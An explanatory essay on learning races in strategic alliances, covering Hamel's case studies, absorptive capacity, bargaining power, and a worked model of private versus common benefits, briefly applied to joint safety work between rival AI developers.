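# Learning races in strategic alliances: private benefits, common benefits and joint AI safety work between rivals

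## What is a learning alliance, and what can a partner take from it?

Firms often form alliances to learn from one another, and sometimes the partner is also a competitor. The close contact that lets a firm pick up its partner's methods also exposes the firm's own methods to the partner. Managers in such an alliance have to balance "trying to learn and trying to protect", as Kale, Singh and Perlmutter put it in *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances* (2000).

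Management scholars have studied this problem since the late 1980s. Much of their work concerns the learning race, in which each partner tries to absorb the other's knowledge first. Whether firms actually race, and who wins, depends first on what a partner can take from the alliance.

### Alliances and learning alliances

A strategic alliance is an agreement between firms to exchange, share or jointly develop something while remaining separate. The management scholar Ranjay Gulati gave a similar definition in 1995. Kale and colleagues quote his definition alongside a narrower one by Mohr and Spekman, which also requires the partners to have compatible goals and acknowledge how much they depend on each other. Gulati's broader definition suits the study of learning races better, because it is often unclear whether the partners' goals are compatible.

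The simplest kind of alliance is a licence, in which one firm pays cash to use another's technology. In a joint development agreement, both firms put people and money into a project. In an equity joint venture, they set up a separate company and share its ownership. Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, classify the alliances in CATI, a large database of technology agreements. Equity joint ventures made up 23 per cent, joint development agreements 22 per cent and licences 19 per cent. Research contracts, customer–supplier partnerships and several other forms were less common. The form affects how much a partner sees. A licensed technology is usually self-contained, so the buyer learns little beyond it, whereas in a joint venture the two firms' staff may work side by side for years.

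A learning alliance is one in which acquiring or creating knowledge is a main aim of the partners. Kale and colleagues have in mind firms that want skills their partner already has, while Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, put more weight on knowledge that neither firm has yet. In practice the two overlap, since engineers who want to invent something jointly must first show each other much of what they know. Partners also learn how to work with each other and how to run alliances in general. Kale and colleagues treat this kind of learning as a separate subject, and the partner loses little from it.

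NUMMI, the car-making venture between General Motors and Toyota, is an example of a learning alliance. General Motors wanted to learn how Toyota managed manufacturing. Toyota wanted to learn how to manage American workers and run a plant in the United States. Toyota also wanted to protect its design of small cars and its handling of suppliers, and General Motors its management of dealerships. Toyota, at least, must have found it hard to teach manufacturing without revealing how it handled suppliers, because running a car plant depends so much on how the parts reach it.

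### What a partner can learn

A firm has access to a skill when it can use the skill through its partner, and has internalized it when it can use it without the partner. Gary Hamel stressed this difference in a 1991 study of how some partners out-learn others, and complained that earlier writers had seldom drawn it clearly. Mowery and colleagues give an example of access in which one firm designs an advanced chip and another manufactures it. The designer gets finished chips but not the ability to make them, so it would have to find another manufacturer if the alliance ended. General Motors, by contrast, would have internalized Toyota's methods once its own plants could run by them with no Toyota staff present.

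An alliance for access can even make the partners less alike, because each can concentrate on its own speciality and leave the rest to the other. So a firm may benefit greatly from its partner's skill without getting any better at that skill itself.

The kind of knowledge also matters. Kale and colleagues, following Kogut and Zander, divide it into information and know-how. Information, such as the dimensions in an engineering drawing, is knowledge that people can write down and pass on without loss to anyone who understands the notation. Know-how is practical skill that people build up over time and find hard to put into words. A technician who can tell from the look of a moulded part which machine setting to change has know-how, and a manual would capture only some of it.

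Information is often enough for access. The chip designer can send a layout, the manufacturer can send back the rules that the layout must meet, and neither needs to understand how the other does its work. Internalization usually takes know-how, which is hard to write down. People learn it by working closely together, over many rounds of trying and correcting. A firm that wants its partner's know-how therefore has to have its own people work alongside the partner's, and they will talk about more than their managers intended.

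### Absorptive capacity and opportunism

A partner can see a skill up close and still fail to learn it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990, *Absorptive Capacity*) used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Part of their evidence is a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first programming language, partly because the Pascal students better understood what programming concepts meant.

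Firms sometimes build up this kind of background without intending to. A firm that does its own research is better able to use research done elsewhere, and one that manufactures a product is quicker to recognize the value of a new way to make it. A firm can also invest in this background directly, by sending staff for advanced technical training. If it neglects a field early on, it may be unable to enter that field later.

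Cohen and Levinthal supply the further argument needed to go from students to firms. What an engineer learns at the partner's site is of little use unless colleagues elsewhere in the firm can understand it and act on it. A firm's absorptive capacity therefore depends on communication between departments as well as on the people who meet the partner. But staff who all share one narrow expertise may communicate very well with each other and still miss what outsiders know.

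If this is right, the partner best able to learn a firm's methods will tend to be in the same line of work, which often means a competitor. Özman and Llerena, in *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, offer some evidence from 128 technology alliances from 1984 to 1987. They measured the overlap between two firms' technologies by how often the firms' patents cited each other in the five years before the alliance and the five years after. Pairs with more overlap beforehand had more afterwards, which they read as a sign of learning. But two firms that often cited each other's patents before an alliance would probably have gone on doing so whether or not the alliance taught them anything, and the sample contains no pairs without an alliance for comparison. Özman and Llerena also argue that firms can have too much overlap to learn from each other, because they already know nearly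 the same things, or too little to understand what they see.

A partner may be able to learn things it isn't entitled to learn. Opportunism means pursuing one's own gain by breaking the letter or the spirit of an agreement. In a learning alliance, this typically means absorbing or stealing know-how that the other firm regards as its core. When General Motors studied Toyota's manufacturing, it was using their venture as intended. If its staff had gone on to copy how Toyota handled suppliers, Toyota might well have called that opportunism, even though General Motors might have seen it as part of the same lesson.

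Contracts settle such disputes badly. Partners often cannot foresee what knowledge their joint work will produce, or tell it apart from what each already knew. Arora and colleagues add that a court may be unable to verify whether a firm did its best to share. Steve Steinhilber, who led strategic alliances at the network-equipment company Cisco, counted "residuals" among the most contentious points in negotiating confidentiality terms. Residuals are the general knowledge and skills that employees keep after seeing a partner's confidential material. An engineer who has seen a better way of doing something cannot unlearn it, and may later use it without meaning any harm.

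### Nypro and Vistakon

An alliance over contact lenses shows that managers fear integrating their teams too closely with a partner's. Nypro, which made plastic parts by injection moulding, and Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, set out to develop single-use moulds for disposable contact lenses. Arora and colleagues rely on Clayton Christensen's account of the project in a 1994 Harvard Business School case. The engineers had to solve many problems jointly, but attempts to integrate the two teams more fully led to conflict because Nypro's senior managers opposed them.

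Nypro had reason to be careful. It held several patents, but much of its technology consisted of improvements to the manufacturing process, which it protected as trade secrets. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its value once competitors learn it. In moulding, much of the secret is likely to be know-how that visiting engineers pick up by working alongside their hosts.

One fear was that Vistakon's engineers might learn Nypro's trade secrets and then take jobs with competing injection moulders, which would have the background needed to use them. This could happen without any wrongdoing by Vistakon, and Vistakon would gain nothing from it.

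Nypro's managers also feared that Vistakon would develop a rival technology. Vistakon was free to explore other ways of making lenses while its programme with Nypro continued, so it could have used Nypro's knowledge to make Nypro unnecessary. It would have had to absorb a fair amount of that knowledge, enough to build a working process. The threat could cost Nypro money even if Vistakon never acted on it. Arora and colleagues argue that the possibility alone influenced how the two firms divided the value of their joint project.

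If the moulds succeeded, Nypro would also be negotiating further supply contracts with Vistakon, which would by then understand Nypro's manufacturing process and could use that knowledge to hold down Nypro's prices. Vistakon could do this without being able to mould anything itself. Estimating Nypro's costs would presumably be enough, and some of that estimate would rest on simple facts, such as how long a machine takes to make one part.

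These losses differ in who gains and in how much the partner must learn, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others. If Vistakon promised never to develop a rival process, its engineers could still change jobs and its purchasing managers could still ask for a discount. Later theorists call gains such as a rival technology private benefits, because only one partner earns them. Both partners share common benefits, such as the profits on the new lens.

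The project needed Nypro's engineers, so Nypro could not avoid the danger by keeping them at home. Arora and Merges, in *Property Rights, Firm Boundaries, and R&D Inputs*, model this kind of relationship, in which a supplier adapts its general technology to one buyer's needs. This work can bring "synergies", where joint effort reveals new uses for the technology, and "leakage", where existing information gets out. A meeting where engineers from both firms work on a mould may well produce some of each.

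The partners stayed together, but they shared less than they might have. Arora and colleagues report that Nypro's managers worried about the three losses, but do not say that any of them happened. The two engineering teams did remain further apart than the people who tried to integrate them had wanted. That loss was harder to see, because nobody can say what a closer team would have developed.

The members of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American semiconductor manufacturers, also kept their alliance going but narrowed what they did in it, as Nypro and Vistakon did on a smaller scale. SEMATECH first aimed to develop a complete, state-of-the-art production process at its facility in Austin. But the members were reluctant to share their expertise in production processes, which was central to each one's competitive position. Some were also a good deal more advanced than others, so the leaders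 risked carrying the rest. According to a 1994 history by Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, quoted by Arora and colleagues, the consortium then changed its agenda to spreading knowledge and transferring technology.

### Rival AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same question when they work together on safety. Joint safety work, which can involve research, testing or exchanging information, is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. But a researcher who tests a rival's model, or hears how the rival made it safer, may also learn something that helps to build a stronger or cheaper one. The researcher's company could use this capability-relevant insight in a competing model, or an employee could take it to a new job. Frontier developers are unusually well prepared to absorb each other's knowledge because they all work on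 the same kind of product.

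## How does one partner out-learn the other?

In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japanese companies were learning far more from joint ventures than their American partners were. Robert Reich and Eric Mankin argued this in a 1986 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Joint Ventures with Japan Give Away Our Future". They observed that in a growing number of these ventures the Japanese partner did the complex production work, while the American partner handled simpler assembly and sales. The American firm got a good product cheaply, but its staff lost the practice they would need to make the next one.

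One of their examples was Houdaille Industries, an American maker of machine tools. In 1982 Houdaille began asking Washington to block competing Japanese tools, accusing Japanese firms of using subsidies to dump them on the market. When that failed, it asked the Reagan administration to deny a 10 per cent tax credit to American companies that bought Japanese machines. The administration refused, and Houdaille turned to a joint venture with a Japanese toolmaker.

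A writer in the Los Angeles Times (1989) questioned this picture during a dispute over a plan to develop the FSX fighter aircraft with Japan. The writer conceded that many past agreements had been "porous", but thought it was an illusion that all technical knowledge started in the United States and flowed outwards.

Reich and Mankin could see which partner did which work, but that does not establish what either partner learned or why one learned more. In his 1991 study, *Competition for Competence and Inter-partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances*, Gary Hamel tried to answer those questions by talking to the people involved.

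### Hamel's nine alliances

According to Weitlaner (1997), in *Organizational learning processes in international strategic alliances*, Hamel wanted to know whether international alliances redistribute skills between the partners. The question had become pressing because large firms were forming so many alliances. Until the late 1970s, General Motors had avoided ventures it did not control, but from 1983 onwards it formed 55 joint ventures.

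Hamel had little existing theory to test, so he built one from cases, using a method sociologists call grounded theory. The researcher compares cases, works out categories that explain their differences, and looks for further cases likely to challenge or extend those categories. Hamel therefore chose his nine alliances for contrast rather than trying to make them typical. He interviewed managers who had worked in them and disguised the firms when he quoted the managers.

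We can learn from nine cases chosen in this way how one partner out-learns another, but not how often it happens. The interviews also depend on memory. Managers may remember the learning as more deliberate than it was, whether by a former partner that has become a competitor or by their own firm when it learned a great deal. Hearing from both partners helps, but it was not always possible. *Collaborate with your competitors* (Hamel, Prahalad and Doz, 1989) drew on a related study of 15 alliances, with access to both partners in only about half.

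Hamel reached five conclusions:

- Some partners are better at learning than others.
- When one partner learns more, bargaining power shifts towards it.
- Stability and a long life may be poor measures of an alliance's success.
- Partners may have competitive aims towards each other as well as cooperative ones.
- The way partners deal with each other from day to day may affect learning more than the legal structure of the alliance.

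The last of these is the most surprising, since managers often negotiate hard over structure. Hamel and colleagues thought that whether a firm held 51 or 49 per cent of a joint venture might matter much less than how fast each partner learned. Bruce Kogut had argued in 1988 that structure matters a good deal, because a joint venture, unlike a licence, can transfer knowledge that is bound up with how an organization works. Both claims may be true. Structure may affect how much the partners learn altogether, but because they share the same structure, it cannot by itself explain why one learns more than the other.

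Hamel compared an alliance to a membrane through which skills pass, sometimes more easily in one direction. He attributed the difference to the partners' learning intent, transparency and receptivity.

### Learning intent

Hamel defined intent as a firm's "initial propensity to view collaboration as an opportunity to learn". A firm with an internalization intent wants to acquire its partner's skill, while one with a substitution intent wants its partner to keep supplying something the firm itself does badly. Hamel also found firms that mainly wanted to pool resources for a project too big for either alone and had little interest in each other's skills.

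According to *Do firms create value through international strategic alliances?* (2009), Hamel thought that most of the Western firms had a substitution intent, while the Japanese firms explicitly set out to internalize their partners' skills. Hamel and colleagues quote a Western executive who saw no reason to invest in making a product that the firm could buy from a secure source, and who added, "This is a comfortable relationship for us." They also quote a Japanese executive who told employees that collaboration was second best, but that being unable to do what their partner could do after four years would be worse still.

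The Western executive's position was defensible, because learning to manufacture something costs money, and a firm with a reliable supplier may have better uses for it. Hamel argued that a firm is more likely to want to internalize a skill if its managers see competition as a contest over skills as well as products. A firm that makes one product may be happy to buy a component, but learning to make it is worth much more if the same skill would improve ten products or let the firm enter a new business.

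The Japanese electronics company NEC used alliances in this way. Hamel and colleagues credit a series of partnerships, above all one with the American firm Honeywell, with helping NEC reach a leading position in computers, semiconductors and telecommunications. NEC did this while spending a smaller share of its revenue on research than several competitors.

Senior managers seldom see the partner's work up close, so engineers and other operating staff must also want to learn and know what to look for. Hamel and colleagues accompanied a Japanese development engineer on a tour of a partner's factory. The engineer noted the plant's layout, the number of production stages, the speed of the line and the number of workers, even though the alliance did not cover joint manufacturing and the engineer had no responsibility for manufacturing in their own company.

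This story is more persuasive than an executive's account of what the firm had intended, because the researchers watched it happen. Intent is otherwise hard to separate from results, because people readily infer that a firm that learned a lot meant to, and the firm's own managers may be glad to agree. To test whether intent causes learning, a researcher would have to measure intent at the start, before anyone knew how the alliance would turn out.

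### Transparency

Transparency is how open a firm's knowledge is to its partner. A firm can partly control this by deciding which sites the partner may visit and which questions its staff may answer. But some skills are easier to see and copy than others, whatever the firm decides.

Hamel and colleagues argued that many Western firms were at a disadvantage because what they brought to an alliance was easier to copy than what their Asian partners brought. The Western firms tended to contribute a technology, often one that engineers could set out in drawings and specifications. Their partners tended to contribute manufacturing skill, which depends on training, suppliers, quality control, product design and much else. A visitor could copy one practice, such as keeping stocks of parts low, and still be unable to run a plant nearly as well. So even if both partners were equally willing to share,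 the Western firm would usually give away more.

Language made the difference greater, because Japanese staff were more likely to know English than Western staff were to know Japanese. They could therefore read more of their partner's documents and follow more of its conversations. Hamel also thought firms with a strong sense of who was an insider were harder for a partner's staff to get to know.

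A firm that improves quickly is less exposed to its partner's learning, because by the time the partner has learned one version of a process, the firm may be using a better one. To keep up, the partner would have to learn how the firm makes improvements, which is harder to see than any particular improvement.

How much one partner learns from the other depends a lot on individual engineers. People who are proud of their work like to explain it, especially to someone who understands it and asks good questions. A Japanese manager told Hamel and colleagues that the firm's people felt no need to reveal what they knew. They were happy to listen, and if they were patient they usually learned what they wanted.

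The number of contact points also matters. In one alliance between a European and an American company, the American firm had a single point of contact at its partner, while the European firm could go to every American division that took part. If one division refused a request, the Europeans asked another. Nobody at the American company knew how much the partner had been told overall. This difference in access did not appear in the written agreement, which is probably the best evidence for Hamel's claim that process matters more than structure.

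### Receptivity

Receptivity is a firm's willingness and ability to take in what its partner knows. The ability is much the same as absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal traced to a firm's existing knowledge. Hamel added willingness. A firm may have excellent engineers who learn nothing from a partner because they think it has nothing to teach them.

A Japanese executive told Hamel and colleagues that Western partners arrived with the attitude of teachers, which suited the Japanese firm because its own people had the attitude of students. A firm that has led its industry for years will probably find it hard to act as a student. It may also have to unlearn methods that once worked well, and some of its managers will have built their careers on those methods.

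Too little confidence can be as bad as too much. If the partner is very far ahead, staff may see that its factory is better but not what they could change first. Hamel thought that firms in this position needed to find intermediate steps between their own level and their partner's, or the size of the gap would discourage them.

A firm also learns more easily if it has a similar operation of its own. An engineer who sees a new way of setting up a machine can then try it in their own factory, find out what goes wrong, and return with better questions. A firm that has closed its factory because its partner now does the manufacturing has nowhere to try anything. This is one way a substitution intent can reduce a firm's receptivity later, even if new managers want to learn.

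Finally, what one employee learns has to reach others, as Cohen and Levinthal stressed. One firm that Hamel studied asked its staff each day what they had learned from the partner and recorded the answers. At a Japanese company, a manager regularly visited all the employees who worked in alliances, found out what each had learned, and passed it on to the departments that could use it.

### Are some countries' firms better learners?

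In most of these examples, an attentive Japanese firm learns more than its careless Western partner. Hamel also suggested that British firms were as arrogant and unreceptive as American ones, and that French firms learned almost as well as Japanese ones. Mowery and colleagues objected that such claims were "extraordinarily broad generalizations from minimal evidence", and added that nobody had clearly explained how a whole country's firms would acquire or keep such a trait.

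The evidence was mixed. Mowery and colleagues cite a survey of American and Japanese firms by Edwin Mansfield, published in 1988, which suggested that Japanese firms were more effective at commercializing innovations based on outside technology, as one would expect if they tried harder to learn. But Mowery's own earlier research on alliances had suggested otherwise, and the best-known stories of Japanese success may not have been representative. Mowery and colleagues then used patent citations to test the claim about national differences.

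Hamel's three factors offer a simpler explanation than national character. In the decades after the Second World War, many Japanese firms were behind their American partners in technology and knew it. They had more to learn and less to unlearn, and what they wanted to learn was often already written down. Any firm in that position might have behaved much the same. If so, these learning habits should fade once the firm catches up, and a former leader that has fallen behind should get better at learning from its partners.

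### From learning to bargaining power

In Hamel's account, bargaining power in an alliance depends on which partner needs the other more, which depends on how much the alliance matters to each and what each could do without it. A firm that has internalized its partner's skill can do more without the alliance, so it has a better outside option, meaning what it would earn if it left now with what it has learned so far.

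Suppose a joint venture earns 100 a year, and each partner could earn 20 on its own. Staying together is worth an extra 60, and if they split that equally, each partner gets 50. Now suppose the first partner learns enough to earn 50 on its own, while the second learns nothing. The extra value of staying together falls to 30. If they split that equally, the first partner gets 65 and the second gets 35, although the venture still earns 100. If the first partner later learns enough to earn 90 alone, no division of the 100 will satisfy both, and the venture will probably end.

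The stronger partner may therefore ask for new terms long before it leaves. It might want a larger share of the profits, more control or a lower price for what it buys. The weaker partner will find it hard to refuse, particularly if it has closed its own operations in the meantime. In the worst case, the weaker partner still depends on a firm that no longer needs it.

An executive of an American industrial products company told Hamel that over a 20-year alliance, its Japanese partner had "learned the business from us, mastered our process technology" and now challenged the American firm outside Japan. Hamel argued that the alliance may have lasted so long because one partner still had something to learn and the other had not noticed what it was losing, which makes longevity a poor measure of success. A firm that leaves after three years because it has learned what it came for has no reason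 to consider the alliance a failure.

A firm may learn how its partner does something today without learning how to keep improving it. If it then leaves the alliance, it will start to fall behind again. Hamel thought a firm could keep up without its partner only if it had learned deeply enough, had the discipline to keep improving, and sold enough to pay for the necessary investment. A small firm might understand everything its partner does but not sell enough to afford a factory.

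*Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (Inkpen and Beamish, 1997) uses the same reasoning to explain why so many international joint ventures are unstable. It focuses mainly on what a foreign firm learns about the local market. A foreign firm often takes a local partner because it does not know the country's customers, officials and ways of doing business. As its managers learn these things, it needs the local partner less, until the original bargain is obsolete. The firm can then try to buy the partner out or set up on its own.

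Reich and Mankin feared that American firms would lose their production skills to Japanese partners, including in ventures on American soil, whereas Inkpen and Beamish were concerned that a foreign partner might acquire the local firm's knowledge of its own country. A venture can involve both kinds of learning. If the partners learn from each other at about the same speed, neither necessarily gains much bargaining power, but both will have less reason to stay in the venture.

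Inkpen and Beamish define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them regards as unplanned and premature. A separation after five years would not count if both firms had agreed to it at the outset, but it would if one had secretly planned to leave once it had learned enough, because the other did not expect it. The same event can therefore be instability for one partner and success for the other, which fits Hamel's view of longevity.

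Their paper offers a theory but doesn't test it, and the causation could run the other way. A foreign firm that is already unhappy with its local partner has good reason to start learning about the market so that it is ready to leave, in which case the instability would cause the learning. There is also some evidence that a shift in power isn't enough to end a venture. Steensma, Barden and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution and internalization of international joint ventures in a transitioning economy*, studied joint ventures in Hungary and found that an imbalance of power between the parent companies led one of them to take full ownership only in combination with another condition.

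### Advice to managers

By the late 1980s some Western managers had concluded that alliances with Asian competitors were too dangerous. Arthur D. Little's *Collaborating With Potential Competitors*, which also presents the five-year study of 15 alliances, accepts that such ventures could give a new competitor a cheap way to acquire technology and reach new markets. But developing products and markets had become so expensive that few firms could afford to avoid alliances altogether, so the paper recommends that Western firms get better at them.

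Hamel and colleagues told managers to treat collaboration as another form of competition. A firm should decide what it wants to learn before it signs, and work out what its partner wants. It should tell employees at every level which skills are off limits, then keep track of what the partner asks for and what it gets. Senior managers negotiate the agreement, but engineers and other operating staff decide from day to day how much knowledge passes to the partner. Occasional complaints from the partner's senior managers that these staff are unhelpful may be a good sign.

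The firm can also use the agreement to limit what its partner sees, by covering one technology instead of a whole range or by releasing knowledge in stages. Hamel and colleagues describe a venture in which Motorola was to give Toshiba its microprocessor technology bit by bit, and only as Toshiba helped it sell more semiconductors in Japan.

At the same time, the firm should learn as much as it can, including things outside the formal agreement. Even when it cannot master a skill, it can find out how good its partner is at it and use that as a target. Some analysts thought Toyota was doing this at NUMMI. While General Motors studied Toyota's methods, Toyota could find out whether General Motors was capable of catching up.

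Hamel and colleagues thought an alliance could work without either partner losing. JVC, a Japanese electronics company, and Thomson, a French one, both made video recorders and knew they were trading skills. Thomson wanted product technology and manufacturing skill, while JVC wanted to learn how to sell in Europe's many separate markets. Each thought it was as likely to gain as the other. Small partners facing a much larger rival may also be safe with each other for a long time, because each needs the other's help.

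The advice works best when only one partner follows it. A careful firm can learn a great deal from a careless one, as several of the Japanese firms seem to have done. But if both partners tell their engineers to ask about everything and reveal as little as possible, each firm will learn less than it hoped, and the engineers may share too little to do the joint work well.

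## How do private and common benefits decide who races and who leaves?

Hamel thought that whether a firm wanted to internalize its partner's skills depended largely on how its managers saw competition. *The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) looks instead at what each firm stands to gain. It presents an economic model in which two partners learn from each other and each spends its own resources to do so. In this model, a firm may leave partway through, without ill will or a broken promise, simply because it learns faster than its partner and would gain too little from waiting.

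### Two streams of benefit

In the 1998 model, a firm's gain is a private benefit only if it comes from using the partner's skills in fields unrelated to the alliance. Common benefits come from the alliance's own field, where the partners jointly apply what both have learned. The partners need not earn equal amounts of either.

Suppose Nypro's engineers had learned to make more precise moulds while working on Vistakon's contact lenses, and Nypro had then used this skill for customers in other industries. The extra profit from those customers would have been a private benefit to Nypro.

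Private and common benefits start at different times. A firm can earn private benefits as soon as it has learned enough to use the skill elsewhere. Common benefits depend on what both firms have learned, so they cannot start until the slower partner has also finished learning. Most of the model's predictions follow from this difference in timing.

Learning also costs money for as long as it goes on. The firm pays the engineers who work with the partner and gives up the other work they could have done. It can spend more in the hope of learning sooner. In the model, as Kale and colleagues summarize it, the gains a firm expects determine how many resources it puts into learning, which in turn determine how well it learns.

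A firm stays in an alliance as long as the benefits still to come are worth more than the cost of getting them. Benefits it already has don't count, so a skill it has learned from its partner gives it no reason to stay, however valuable, if it can use that skill elsewhere whether or not it leaves.

### When all benefits are private

The learning race is purest in an alliance with no joint product, where each firm only wants to take a skill home. Khanna and colleagues concluded that a firm has no reason to stay once it has learned the skill, because it would go on paying and get nothing for it. The slower partner then has nobody to learn from. Each firm knows this in advance, so it tries to finish first, or at least not long after the other.

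A learning race differs from a patent race, where one firm's success deprives the other of the prize. In a learning race, both firms could learn what they wanted if the faster one waited, and the slower one loses only because the faster one gains nothing by waiting.

Even so, economists' work on patent races helps explain how hard each firm will try. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) studied a race in which two firms must each complete two stages of research, and luck affects how long each stage takes. They found that the leader puts more into research than the follower, and that both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. The leader has less left to do, so its spending is more likely to win the prize than the follower's. When the two are level, a little extra effort from either could settle the race.

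The follower stays in the race because progress depends partly on luck. In similar models where effort always brings progress, even a tiny lead can make the other firm drop out at once. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had randomly matched, anonymous pairs play such races in a laboratory. Average effort was highest when the two players were tied.

In a learning alliance, the partners also teach each other. If the follower loses hope of catching up, it may withdraw its engineers, leaving the leader with nobody to learn from. So a leader that has not quite finished learning may want its partner to believe that they are still level.

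### When all benefits are common

If neither firm has any use for the skill outside the alliance, finishing first brings a firm nothing by itself, because the benefits start only when its partner has finished too. The leader would do better to help its partner than to hurry, since each month sooner that the slower firm finishes brings the benefits a month closer for both. The leader might send its best engineers to explain things, or let the partner's staff see more of its factory.

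Khanna and colleagues concluded that in this case the partners behave like a single firm. Kapmeier (2003), in *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances*, combines their argument with Grossman and Shapiro's to work out how spending would change over time in a project with two milestones. Both partners spend at a steady rate until they reach the first milestone, then increase their spending because the project is now more likely to succeed and so is worth more to them.

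But two firms with the same goal may not spend as one firm would. Suppose the slower partner could finish sooner by spending an extra 10, and that this would be worth 8 to each firm. A single firm would spend 10 to gain 16, but the slower partner alone would not spend 10 to gain 8, so the two firms would have to agree to share the cost. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) mention two dangers in alliances: learning races and free-riding, in which a partner enjoys the common benefits while leaving the effort to others. Common benefits give a firm a reason to stay, but it may still do less than its share of the work.

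### What the leader and the laggard do

Most alliances offer both private and common benefits. Khanna and colleagues argued that competition between the partners is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large compared with its common ones. While both firms are still learning, private benefits give each a reason to hurry, but each also has a reason to care whether the other keeps up, because of the common benefits. A firm that stands to gain a lot from private benefits and little from common ones will focus on its own learning and do little to help its partner.

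Once the leader has finished, its decision is simpler. It weighs the common benefits it would earn by staying against the cost of waiting for the laggard. If the laggard is far behind, waiting will be expensive, and even fairly large common benefits may not be enough to keep the leader in the alliance.

The laggard can often predict whether the leader will wait for it. If it expects the leader to wait, it can carry on at its own pace. If it expects to be left behind, it may spend more to try to finish in time, give up early to save money, or reveal less so that the leader takes longer to learn. Any of these responses may damage the alliance well before either partner leaves.

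The leader can leave without opportunism by honouring every clause of the agreement and then declining to extend it. A contract that forbids stealing trade secrets will not help a laggard whose partner has learned only what it was supposed to learn and now wants to leave.

### Relative scope

The ratio of private to common benefits depends on how much business a firm does outside the alliance. Khanna and colleagues measured this by relative scope, the share of a firm's markets that the alliance covers.

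Suppose firm A sells in 20 markets and its alliance with firm B covers four of them. A's relative scope is 4/20, or 0.2. If B sells in five markets, including the same four, its relative scope is 4/5, or 0.8. If what a firm learns is equally useful in all its markets, a firm with relative scope *s* gets a share *s* of the value of that learning as common benefits and 1 − *s* as private benefits. The ratio of private to common benefits is then (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is 4 for A and 0.25 for B.

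A is therefore more likely than B to want to internalize its partner's skill, even if the managers of both firms think about competition the same way.

Relative scope can also change without any change in the alliance itself. If A started with ten markets, its relative scope was 0.4. Expanding into ten more has halved that figure and given A many more places to use what it learns. B's managers might miss this if they followed only the joint project, so they would have to watch A's acquisitions and new businesses as well as its engineers.

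Relative scope is only a rough guide to private benefits, because markets differ in size and a skill that is valuable in one may be useless in another. A low relative scope leaves room for private benefits, but a firm gets them only if it can use its partner's skill outside the alliance. A firm with a relative scope of 0.2 would have no private benefits if its partner's skill applied only to contact lenses.

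### An example with numbers

In this example with invented figures, firms A and B each have something to learn from the other, and the lesson is worth 100 to each firm once it can use it everywhere. Relative scope determines how much of the 100 is private benefit and how much is common benefit.

| | Relative scope | Private benefits | Common benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
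| Firm B | 0.8 | 20 | 80 |
| Firm A in a wider alliance | 0.4 | 60 | 40 |

Each firm pays 5 a month to take part. Firm A needs 10 months to finish learning and Firm B needs 15, so waiting for B would cost A 25 over the five extra months.

After ten months A has learned enough to earn its private benefits of 80, which it will keep whether it stays or leaves. Staying would cost 25 and bring common benefits of 20, so A leaves and is 5 better off.

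A's departure costs B far more than it saves A. B had five months to go and would have spent another 25 to receive 100. If a half-finished lesson is worth nothing and B cannot learn the rest alone, B loses the difference of 75. B would therefore be willing to pay A a little over 5 to stay, although A might demand much more once it saw how badly B needed it to stay.

If B foresees this at the start, it may try to learn faster. Suppose it could finish in ten months by spending 8 a month instead of 5. It would spend 80 on a lesson worth 100, for a net gain of 20, instead of spending 50 and getting nothing. So B may race hard even though most of its benefits are common, because it wants to finish before A leaves rather than to get ahead of A.

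The partners could also widen the alliance to cover eight of A's 20 markets, which would raise A's relative scope to 0.4. A would then get common benefits of 40 after ten months, at a cost of 25, so it would stay. With these costs, A stays whenever its relative scope is above 0.25.

A might not like the wider alliance, however. In the narrow one, it earns 80 and pays 50 over ten months, for a net gain of 30. In the wider one, it earns the full 100 but pays 75 over 15 months, for a net gain of 25. If B would join either alliance, A prefers the narrow one. But if B cannot learn any faster and refuses to join an alliance that A is sure to leave, A must choose between 25 and nothing. A may then agree to widen the alliance, because B can see that this gives A a reason to stay.

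### A broader definition of private benefits

The example assumes that A, acting alone, can use what it has learned only in markets outside the alliance. If it leaves, it gives up everything it would have earned in the markets the alliance covers. This follows from Khanna and colleagues' definition of private benefits as gains in unrelated fields.

Khanna used a broader definition in a separate article the same year, *The Scope of Alliances* (Khanna, 1998). There, private benefits go to only some of the participants, while common benefits go to all of them. In an alliance of three firms, a gain that only two of them share would be private. Under this definition, the gain also does not have to come from an unrelated field.

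The difference between the definitions matters when a partner might become a rival. The rival lens-making technology that Nypro feared would have benefited only Vistakon, but in the same field as the alliance. That benefit fits neither of the 1998 model's two categories, though it counts as private under the broader definition.

It could also change A's decision in the example. Suppose A could leave the wider alliance and use its lesson to compete with B in the markets they had planned to share, and that this would be worth 20 to A. Staying would still be worth 15, the common benefits of 40 minus the cost of 25. A would now leave, although its relative scope is still 0.4. When partners sell much the same product, as frontier AI developers do, a high relative scope may therefore do little to keep a partner from leaving.

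Arora and colleagues divide the gains differently. They argue that if a firm can use what it has learned without harming the alliance, the gain makes the alliance more attractive to that firm and no less attractive to its partner. They worry about what they call rival benefits, which a firm can get only by ending the alliance. On this view, A leaves because the common benefits are too small to justify waiting, not because of the 80 it earns in unrelated markets. That is correct about the final decision, but a large private benefit can still harm the alliance earlier by giving A a reason to spend its time learning for itself when it could be helping B.

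Khanna thought that choosing an alliance's scope was among the most important tasks for managers forming one, and that academics had paid it too little attention. Much earlier research had concentrated on the costs of making and enforcing agreements. Khanna started instead from the benefits each partner would receive, because this makes it easier to see how a firm's other activities affect an alliance that has no control over them. Because of these effects, a researcher who studies one alliance in isolation may not be able to explain why it ended.

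### Kapmeier's simulations

The worked example treats learning as a single lesson that a firm has either finished or not. Florian Kapmeier, a management researcher at the University of Stuttgart, built two computer simulations in which knowledge, trust and staffing change from week to week and affect one another.

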